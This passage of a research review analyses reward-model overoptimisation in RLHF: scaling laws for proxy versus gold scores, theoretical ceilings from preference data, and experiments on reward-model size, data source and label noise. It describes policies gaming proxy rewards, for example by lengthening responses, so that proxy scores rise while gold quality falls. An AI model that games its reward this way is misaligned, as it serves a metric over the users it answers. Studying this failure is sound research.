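In each formula, a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the gains erode as optimisation continues. The researchers fitted a and b separately for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so values of b aren't comparable between the two methods.

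For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with its logarithm, and b fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a served for every size, and only b fell. In that formula, log d is zero when d = 1, so at 1 nat the gold score equals a whatever the size of the proxy. All the benefit of a larger proxy comes later. (Below 1 nat the formula even gives smaller proxies the higher score. The researchers warn that it probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.)

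They connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy's scores makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as in the noise model described earlier, but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of b, to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The proxy would learn to reward length, and optimisation would push the policy towards answers longer than any the proxy had trained on, where extra length no longer helps. On this reading, b declines as proxies get larger because larger proxies learn rules that work better on unfamiliar responses.

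#### Where the gold score peaks

The formulas give the best gold score a policy can reach against each proxy. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is

a − 2·b·d

The peak is where the slope equals zero:

d = a / (2b), KL = a² / (4b²), gold = a² / (4b)

(The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum scores gives a/(2b), but that is the value of d at the peak, not its height.)

To illustrate how much b matters with invented values, suppose two proxies both have a = 1, but b is 0.4 for the smaller and 0.2 for the larger.

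| | b = 0.4 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| KL at the peak | 1.56 nats | 6.25 nats |
| Samples per prompt at the peak | about 12 | about 1,400 |
| Peak gold score | 0.625 | 1.25 |

Halving b doubles the peak gold score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. At 6.25 nats, where the gold score peaks under the larger proxy, the gain under the smaller proxy has fallen to zero, since 2.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 2.5) = 0. With only 12 samples per prompt, the gold scores would be much closer, at 0.625 for the smaller proxy and 0.94 for the larger.

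With a held constant, equal reductions in b also raise the peak gold score by increasing amounts. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak by 0.21, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 raises it by 0.42. On the most optimistic reading of the size trend, b would keep falling by the same amount with every doubling of the proxy until it reached zero at some finite size, and the gold score would then never turn down. But the largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, and the fitted trend doesn't show whether b levels off beyond that.

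For reinforcement learning, the slope is

a − b·log d − b

which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(a/b − 1), gold = b·d

Substituting the first expression into the formula gives the second, because a − b·(a/b − 1) = b. Small changes in b move the peak substantially because b appears inside an exponential. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at 20 nats. Lowering b by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak to 41 nats and raises the peak gold score to 2.24.

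This sensitivity benefits larger proxies, but it also makes forecasts less reliable, because a developer who misjudged b by an eighth would stop training at half or twice the right divergence. The gold score would fall proportionally less, since the curve is fairly flat near its peak. With b = 0.35, stopping at 20 nats instead of 41 gives a gold score of 2.13, 5% below the peak.

#### How well the laws predict

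Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats. The formula then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and extended the curve to the rest. This was an easier test because they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula.

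Both tests extend the amount of optimisation, but neither predicts the coefficients of a proxy larger than those used in the fit. They are therefore stronger evidence for the shape of each curve than for the trend across proxy sizes.

The proxy scores were harder to model. They grew roughly in line with d, but no formula fitted them well, and extrapolations came out too low. This matters because a developer without a gold evaluator sees only the proxy score.

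The experiment also has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. All the main results come from one set of instruction-following prompts, although the researchers saw similar curves in a question-answering project. They mostly used default PPO settings. They expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they caution that the trends may not hold for policies that can.

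Researchers have since found no size at which overoptimisation disappears. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, where b was positive for every proxy they fitted.

### Validation loss and the amount of data

Gao and colleagues reported the proxies' agreement with gold as validation loss and did not give the percentage of pairs ordered correctly. They trained proxies of every size on different numbers of comparisons and measured both the loss and the gold score after best-of-n sampling.

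Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for all sizes, although one might expect a larger model to need fewer examples before it starts to learn. The researchers note that this similarity contradicts some of their other, unpublished results, so it may be peculiar to their set-up.

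One experiment tested whether the small datasets simply gave the proxies too few training steps. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, close to the chance level of 0.693. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons, with the same number of steps, lowered it to 0.655. The gold score after optimisation rose with new comparisons but did not change with repetition.

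These results suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss might withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss through size and the other through data. The researchers compared validation loss with the gold score at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, size helps only by lowering the loss, and a developer could use more comparisons instead when a larger model is too expensive to run. A developer could also choose between proxies by their loss on held-out pairs, without optimising against each one. Proponents of the third position on reward-model size deny that this shortcut is reliable.

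The fitted law for reinforcement learning also suggests how fresh data might help a small proxy. Suppose developers divide training into k rounds, retrain the proxy on new comparisons before each round, and cover a distance of d/k in each. Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Summing the k rounds then gives

gold = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

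The gain over a single round is b·d·log k, so at the same distance a small proxy, with its larger b, gains more from retraining than a large one. The researchers derived this from the formula and did not test it. The expression for the gain also can't hold for very large k, because each round would be so short that it falls in the region near the origin where the law fails.

### The size of the policy

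One might expect a larger policy to exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner. If it did, developers who enlarged the policy would also have to enlarge the reward model for it to withstand the same amount of optimisation.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimising each against proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

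This result offers some support for larger reward models, since it suggests that a proxy's resistance to optimisation depends mainly on the proxy itself. But the evidence is thin, because two sizes can't establish a trend. Wolf and colleagues relied on the same result to justify using a single small policy (410 million parameters) in their study of repeated RLHF, so their experiment doesn't test it again.

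### Recent evidence from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment are small by current standards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers built all four from the open Qwen2.5-Instruct models and trained them on 82,000 preference pairs, more than half from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They generated others by having a strong model write off-topic responses and a weaker model write good ones, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by simply favouring the stronger model.

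They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts with responses that its creators had already ranked:

| Reward model | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98% | 85.09% | 90.54% | 95.64% |
| 14B | 93.22% | 87.72% | 91.62% | 96.63% |
| 32B | 93.56% | 89.04% | 91.76% | 97.09% |
| 72B | 95.15% | 89.69% | 93.92% | 98.40% |

Overall accuracy rises by only 3 points, but this cuts the error rate by about 40%, from 8.0% to 4.9%. The comparison holds only within one model family. A reward model built from the newer Qwen3-14B, in its non-reasoning mode, scored 91.72%, slightly below the older family's 7-billion-parameter model.

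#### Training policies against the four models

Wang and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. They evaluated the policies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's responses with those of a baseline model. ArenaHard scores can include style control, a statistical correction that separates the substance of a response from features such as its length.

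The policy trained against the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on ArenaHard with style control. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses, and its ArenaHard score was substantially worse once style control removed the advantage of length. Response lengths were much more stable with the largest reward model. Gao and colleagues had described this kind of failure in theory, where a feature that correlates with quality in the training pairs stops doing so when the policy optimises for it.

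The benefit extended to mathematics. Accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, was around 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the smallest. On programming tests, the choice of reward model made a difference of less than 1%.

Training against the smallest reward model was also unstable. In early experiments, the policy reached its best result after 350 steps and then collapsed. The researchers changed how they averaged the loss so that long responses no longer carried extra weight, and squeezed the rewards into a range from −1 to 1 so that extreme scores had less influence. With both changes, training remained stable for 950 steps.

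The ArenaHard scores suggest that some of the extra training affected style. Limiting the rewards extended training from 550 steps to 950 and raised the ordinary score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. Differences of a point or two on 500 prompts could be due to chance, though the pattern fits the length problem.

Neither remedy nor a KL penalty was necessary with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different, 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy scored 91.0 without any of the three and 90.0 with all of them. These scores can't be compared with those from the 7-billion-parameter experiments because the policies differ.

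#### What the comparison leaves open

The held-out evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo, came from a different model family than the reward models, which makes the test more independent in that respect than a gold experiment. But Wang and colleagues did not measure how often each reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on the policy's own responses. Their results show that training with larger reward models produced better policies, but not how much of the improvement came from closer agreement.

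The researchers are also cautious about RewardBench. Reward models with low scores on it usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best. They suspect that the benchmark is nearly saturated above 90%, and that a model's particular weaknesses, such as a bias towards long answers, then matter more than another point of accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when the policy's prompts and responses differ substantially from the benchmark's.

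Even with the largest reward model, the researchers restricted the prompts used to train the policy. They used only prompts from the reward model's preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. They also removed mathematical prompts because including them had lowered AIME accuracy by 2% in early experiments.

These experiments provide fewer direct figures for how pairwise agreement with a gold evaluator varies with reward-model size. Aouad and colleagues focused on the gold score after optimisation, and Ono and colleagues' design doesn't isolate the effect of proxy size. Raychev and colleagues tested proxies of various sizes on the same gold-labelled pairs, but their results are central to the case against relying on such tests.

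### Whether larger proxies share the gold evaluator's errors

The gold results leave room for doubt about whether larger reward models are closer to human judgment, because Gao and colleagues built the gold evaluator and every proxy on the same GPT-3 architecture. As a proxy grows, it becomes more like the gold evaluator and may learn that evaluator's peculiar mistakes more easily. Some of the increase in agreement would then come from imitating those mistakes. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that correlation between reward models could keep their results from applying to real human labels.

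A larger proxy can agree more with the gold evaluator and, as a hypothetical example shows, agree either more or less with people. Suppose the gold evaluator disagrees with people on 20 of 100 pairs. A small proxy matches gold on 75 pairs, made up of 60 of the 80 where gold agrees with people and 15 of the 20 where it doesn't. The small proxy therefore matches people on 65 pairs, the 60 plus the 5 where it differs from gold and gold is wrong. A larger proxy matches gold on 80 pairs. If the five extra pairs are all ones where gold agrees with people, the proxy's agreement with people rises to 70. If they are all ones where gold disagrees with people, it falls to 60.

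Two features of Gao and colleagues' experiment count against the pessimistic case. The improvement is smooth across a thousandfold range of sizes, and it appears even between 3 million and 30 million parameters. At 30 million, the proxy is still 200 times smaller than the gold evaluator, so nearness in size can hardly explain the gains at that end. Similar pretraining could still play a part, since the models have that in common at every size.

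The studies that used human labels are stronger evidence. Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both found that larger reward models agreed better with people's choices on held-out pairs. No gold evaluator was involved, so errors shared between models can't explain the result. These studies are weaker evidence about resistance to optimisation, because Bai and colleagues used other reward models to judge the policies in their size comparison.

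Some experimenters try to avoid the problem by making the gold evaluator much larger than the proxies. Wolf and colleagues justify using their gold model in place of human labellers partly because it has 7 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as their largest proxy. A gap that large makes close imitation less likely, but it also means the experiment doesn't test proxies close to the evaluator's size, for which the objection is strongest.

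A more direct test would train proxies of several sizes from two model families and score each with gold evaluators from both. If size helped only when the proxy and gold evaluator came from the same family, shared errors would be the likely explanation. If size helped about equally in all four combinations, errors specific to one family could not be the main cause, though detecting errors common to both families would still require human judges.

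## The case that preference data and the kind of task set the limit

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. Their results show how much more a larger proxy learns from fixed data, but not how much any proxy could learn from it. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on what any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons, and the proxy's size doesn't appear in it. Other experiments suggest that the benefit of size is clearest on tasks with right or wrong answers, and harder to find where people simply prefer one response to another.

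### A ceiling on the gold score

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large collection of possible responses, with gold scores drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible as an answer with probability p. An annotator labels M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the scores or the prompt. The policy then uses the labels to pick an admissible response. It may diverge by at most K nats, on average, from a starting policy that ignores the gold scores.

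However the policy uses the labels, its average gain over the starting policy obeys

gold gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The researchers describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts. If p is 1%, only about one in a hundred of the compared responses is useful for a given prompt. Since p multiplies M, halving p lowers the ceiling as much as discarding half the comparisons.

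With p = 1% and M = 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so the ceiling rises with the divergence K until K reaches 8.7 nats, then stays at 4.2σ. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising when K reaches 2.6 nats, and stays at 2.3σ. The theory therefore implies that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

#### Why the ceiling holds

The proof has one half for the divergence and one for the data.

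The starting policy ignores gold scores, so the scores of its responses follow the original normal distribution. A policy within K nats of it can favour high scores only to a limited extent. A standard inequality for KL divergence gives, for every positive number t,

gold gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M preference pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels provide no information about any other responses, so their expected scores remain average. At best, the policy picks the best admissible response among those compared, or an uncompared one if all the admissible compared responses are below average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible. The expected maximum of m independent normal scores is at most σ√(2 log m) above their mean. A similar calculation shows that the policy's expected score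 is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average, where the added 1 accounts for the option of picking an uncompared response.

This argument assumes the policy has access to the exact gold score of every compared response, which is more information than any set of labels could provide. The ceiling therefore also holds when labels are noisy.

The researchers also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They select about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. The gain has the same form, with √(2M) in place of 2M inside the logarithm. Taking the square root halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the guaranteed gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. When labels are noisy, they rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins and get the same form of guarantee with a smaller constant.

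### The experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and proxies built from Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and formed 300 pairs of responses to each prompt. The datasets ranged from 2 prompts to all 1,000.

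They then measured the peak gold score over best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. They also used exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so no policy has to be trained.

For each proxy size, they fitted a line of the form a + b√(log M) to the peak scores of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those peaks that the line accounts for.

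| Proxy | Exact labels, best-of-n | Exact labels, tilting | Noisy labels, best-of-n | Noisy labels, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | 0.972 | 0.970 | not reported | not reported |

In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones. The researchers suggest the fit is looser because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

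The evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M is strong. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, those forms have R² values of 0.571 and 0.803. A line in log M has an R² of 0.990, almost as high as that of the predicted form, √(log M), and it fits slightly better than that form when the labels are noisy (0.954 against 0.951). With exact labels, statistical tests favour √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies but don't distinguish between them for the smallest.

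The √(log M) and log M curves are hard to tell apart because they barely differ over this range. If they meet at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the gap between them is only 4% of the total rise at about 13,400 comparisons, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. They differ more beyond the data, where a further thousandfold increase in comparisons would add 85% of the rise seen so far under √(log M) and 111% under log M.

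Under either form, more data brings slowly diminishing returns. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) from about 2.53 to 3.55, or 40%. The gold gain can rise by a different percentage because the fitted line has an intercept, a. If a is negative, the gain rises by more than 40%. The theoretical ceiling also rises by more than 40% when p is small. With p = 1%, it rises from 2.3σ to 4.2σ, or 84%.

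The researchers don't estimate p, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. Larger datasets also cover more prompts and allow more training updates. Each update uses 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allows one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement could come from longer training, although Gao and colleagues found that repeating old comparisons improved a proxy much less than adding new ones.

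On all four test prompts checked, the score distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The fit therefore holds even though the scores depart from the normal distribution that the theory assumes.

### What the ceiling leaves to size

In the theory, no reward model of any size can exceed the ceiling, but a particular proxy may fall well short of it. The proxy in the proof assigns each response its exact expected gold score given the labels. Optimising against it never causes overoptimisation, because the policy's average gold score always equals its average proxy score. Overoptimisation does occur with real proxies, and a larger one might come closer to the ideal.

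A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes gold scores are independent. Suppose an answer with an arithmetic error loses to a correct one. Under the theory, that result gives no information about a third answer that nobody compared. But a pretrained language model may detect the same kind of error in the third answer and give it a lower score. The theory leaves out this ability, which is the main reason to expect larger reward models to do better. With no comparisons, the theory's ceiling is zero, as if a pretrained model could judge answers no better than chance.

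The experiment relies on this kind of generalisation. The test prompts were new, so no proxy had trained on any of the 8,192 responses it ranked for each prompt. Taken literally, the theory would allow no gain on these responses. The gain came from what they shared with the training responses, which the theory represents only through p.

One could describe a larger proxy as having a higher p, because it applies each comparison more widely. At 300,000 comparisons, raising p from 1% to 10% lifts the ceiling from 4.2σ to 4.7σ. Size would then help, but with the same diminishing returns as data. The theory gives no reason to think this is the only way size helps.

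The most direct evidence would be the peak gold score at each proxy size. Aouad and colleagues plot these peaks but tabulate only the quality of the fits. Their finding that the law is robust to model size therefore concerns the curve's shape, and a 4-billion-parameter proxy could follow the same law and still score higher at every M.

The fits contain one hint that a larger proxy may make more of its gain from the first few thousand comparisons. Under tilting with exact labels, a line in √M fits the largest proxy less well (R² = 0.721) than the smallest (R² = 0.795), which suggests that the largest proxy's curve bends more sharply.

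In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With each doubling of the data, agreement with preference labels improved least for the 7-billion-parameter models. Gao and colleagues, however, found that larger proxy reward models generally improved faster as data increased. Whether size can replace data therefore seems to depend on the models and datasets.

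### The source of the comparisons

The value of a comparison can depend heavily on its source, though Aouad and colleagues count all comparisons alike. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of posts from each of three websites, treating the post with more net votes as better. The model scored 69.0% on RewardBench with data from Quora, 77.0% with Reddit and 84.4% with Stack Exchange. Changing only the source made a difference of 15 points. In the Nemotron-Cascade comparison, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 3 points on the same benchmark, although those models started much closer to the maximum.

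Shen and colleagues also found that how well the data match the task can matter more than how much data there is. On RewardBench, reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher than those trained on 140,000 from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues collected. Adding more data from the same source often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them.

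In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used 11,000 mathematics questions to compare adding questions to a dataset with adding solutions to each question. For a dataset of a given size, more questions produced a better reward model than more solutions per question. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, so their curve may overstate the benefit of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

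### Reasoning and conversation with 9B and 32B reward models

In the same study, Hou and colleagues compared reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, sampling four responses per prompt.

| Test | Before PPO | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
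| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

The larger reward model did better on all four reasoning tests, by up to 2.5 points, and slightly worse on general knowledge. With sixteen responses per prompt, its advantage on MATH fell to 0.5 points and its disadvantage on MMLU grew to 1.7.

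The result was different on AlignBench, a test of how well a model's answers suit its users. The researchers left out the benchmark's reasoning questions, and the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better on the rest. They suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the preference data, but they didn't test this explanation.

The reward models learned mathematics and programming from answers marked right or wrong, but learned conversation from preferences. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the labels. The larger model may have done better on reasoning because the right-or-wrong labels were more reliable, not because reasoning benefits more from size.

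### Preference tests from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Wang, Lin and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test.

Adversarial tests require a model to reject a response that reads well but contains a mistake or misses the question. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more data at every model size. On objective tests, which have verifiable answers, the smallest model didn't improve on any benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on some and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark.

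Subjective tests used the preferences of Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. More training data didn't reduce the loss on these tests at any model size, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models didn't differ notably.

#### The effect of style

The researchers suspected that differences in style had hidden an improvement. Larger models trained on more data depended less on length and formatting, which would lower their agreement with the test labels wherever the people or models assigning those labels tended to choose long answers. They therefore applied style control, predicting each test label from the reward model's score and the differences in length and formatting, so that the predictions for every reward model used the same style information.

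With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on human labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. The benefit of size was therefore partly real, but more forum data still didn't reduce the loss.

#### Size compared with fine-tuning data

The same study's baselines also allow a comparison of model size and data. The researchers fine-tuned models of both sizes on standard preference datasets, without the forum training. The table gives the models' style-corrected accuracy after training on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and RLHFlow (about 800,000 pairs).

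| Test | 7B, HelpSteer2 | 72B, HelpSteer2 | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users' preferences | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| Helpfulness, mainly GPT-4 labels | 74.3% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Harmlessness, mainly GPT-4 labels | 72.7% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% | 70.2% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 70.7% | 72.8% | 76.6% | 87.8% |

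For Arena users' preferences, the dataset mattered more than model size. The small model trained on RLHFlow did better than the large model trained on HelpSteer2. For knowledge questions, the large model did better even when trained on the smaller dataset. In mathematics, changing the dataset helped the large model more, adding 15 points compared with 6 for the small model. On harmlessness, the large model did worse than the small one with both datasets.

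The two datasets differ in content as well as quantity, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of more comparisons. It does show that larger reward models can do better on subjective preferences. The gain on Arena users' preferences is 1.4 points with HelpSteer2 and 2.0 with RLHFlow. Without the style correction, the HelpSteer2 gain nearly disappears (62.1% to 62.2%), while the RLHFlow gain stays at about 2 points.

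### How noisy labels can hide a gain

Defenders of larger reward models can reply that subjective tests have unreliable labels, which make real improvements look small. Suppose a random fraction e of the test labels is wrong, and a reward model's true accuracy is a. It agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the measured difference in accuracy between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. For example, if a quarter of the labels are wrong, an improvement from 80% to 90% appears as one from 65% to 70%.

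If 30% of the Arena labels were wrong at random, the 2-point gain with RLHFlow would correspond to a gain of about 5 points in true accuracy, from roughly 90% to 95%. The error rate couldn't be much higher than 30%, because even a perfect reward model would then score below the larger model's 68.1%.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%. At 50% noise, every reward model would score 50%, so a test couldn't tell them apart. At lower noise levels, a larger test set can still reveal differences between them.

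This reply works best if the errors are random. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most of the annotator disagreements they examined to causes such as unclear tasks and differing tastes in style. If some people want a short answer and others a detailed one, neither group has made a mistake, and no single ranking can satisfy both, however large the reward model is.

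#### Noise in the training labels

Noise in training labels works differently because it can reduce what a reward model learns. Random errors don't reverse the preferred order if fewer than half the labels are wrong. If everyone prefers A to B and 30% of the labels are flipped, 70% of the labels still favor A, and the best-fitting score gap is 0.85 in A's favor. Noise mostly reduces the model's confidence and increases the number of comparisons it needs.

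*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped a growing share of the labels in Bai and colleagues' dataset. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a DeBERTa model, while it took about 33% to halve the gap for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The larger model was more robust on this measure, although the two models also have different architectures.

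Shen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They flipped 30% of the training labels and measured how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept.

| Training data | 350M model (OPT) | 1B model (TinyLlama) | 7B model (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' data | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

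The largest model kept the smallest share of its best accuracy on every dataset, which fits Hou and colleagues' suggestion that larger reward models overfit noise. The losses are bigger than they look because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that kept 78.9% of a best accuracy of 70% would be right only about 55% of the time. Here too, the models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

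The effect of label noise also depends on the task. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that remained highly accurate on safety comparisons despite heavy random noise in its training labels, and suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. Comparing reward models of different sizes on such a task might show little effect of noise, even if the same models diverged on conversation.

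Aouad and colleagues' design avoids noise in the evaluation because the gold model scores every response directly. Their proxies also come from one model family. Comparing the peak gold scores of the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies under exact and noisy training labels would show whether noise narrows the gap between sizes. Adding noisy runs for the 4-billion-parameter proxy would test whether noise harms the largest model most.

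## The case that agreement on a fixed test set does not predict training results

Defenders of the third position don't expect a proxy that agrees more with the gold evaluator to produce a better policy. Researchers who hold the first two positions generally do, though they disagree about what raises agreement. The most detailed evidence for the third position comes from Raychev and colleagues, who trained two kinds of generative reward model on the same gold labels. The kind that agreed more with the gold evaluator usually produced the worse policy.

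### Answer-Only and Thinking proxies

Raychev and colleagues built their proxies from Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each size in both formats on about 21,800 gold-labelled pairs of Reddit stories.

The researchers trained the Answer-Only proxies with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the letter that matches gold's verdict. They trained the Thinking proxies with GRPO, in which the model writes eight separate analyses of a pair, each ending in a verdict. Each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches gold's and 0 otherwise. The reward ignores the reasoning, so a muddled analysis that ends in the right letter gets the same reward as a sound one.

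The researchers also tried to reward consistency by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when most of the model's verdicts were right in both orders. This had almost no effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also doubles when every correct reward in the group is doubled.

GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter Thinking proxy's agreement with gold from 60.0% to 83.2%, whereas fine-tuning the same model on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B produced only 64.7% agreement. At all five sizes, the Thinking proxy agreed with gold more often than the Answer-Only proxy did, though the difference varied.

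### The reversal in policy training

The researchers then used the proxies to train story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. Each step used 192 prompts, and most runs lasted about 460 steps.

In each of eight settings, they trained one policy against an Answer-Only proxy and another against a Thinking proxy, keeping the sizes the same. The table gives the Answer-Only policy's lead in gold Elo, first at each run's best checkpoint and then averaged over its five best checkpoints. A negative number means the policy trained against the Thinking proxy scored higher.

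| Policy | Proxy | Lead at the peak (95% interval) | Lead over five best (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
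| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

The Answer-Only proxy trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of them. The average lead at the peak is 126 points, so gold would prefer the Answer-Only policy's story about 67% of the time.

The intervals come from resampling gold's stored verdicts, so they leave out the variation between training runs. That variation could be large, and the researchers ran each setting only once per format. If the eight settings were independent coin tosses, Answer-Only would win at least seven about 3.5% of the time. But half of the settings use 4-billion-parameter proxies, so one unusually good or bad proxy could affect four rows of the table.

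Comparing peaks also makes the Thinking proxies look better than comparing final checkpoints would. From peak to final checkpoint, policies trained against Thinking proxies lost 130 points on average, while those trained against Answer-Only proxies lost 60. A developer who trained to the end would therefore see an average difference of nearly 200 points between the two groups.

#### The 4-billion-parameter runs

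The runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy and proxy show how the reversal happened. Raychev and colleagues compared the trained proxies with off-the-shelf Qwen3 models of the same size, which had not been trained on gold labels. With the Answer-Only format, the policy peaked at 961 gold Elo when optimized against the trained proxy and 476 when optimized against the off-the-shelf one. With the Thinking format, the peaks were 803 and 542.

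The policy trained against the Thinking proxy was overoptimised after step 320, when its gold rating peaked. By step 460, its gold rating had fallen 300 points to 501, although its proxy rating had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. At that gap, gold would rate the step-320 policy's story higher than the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time.

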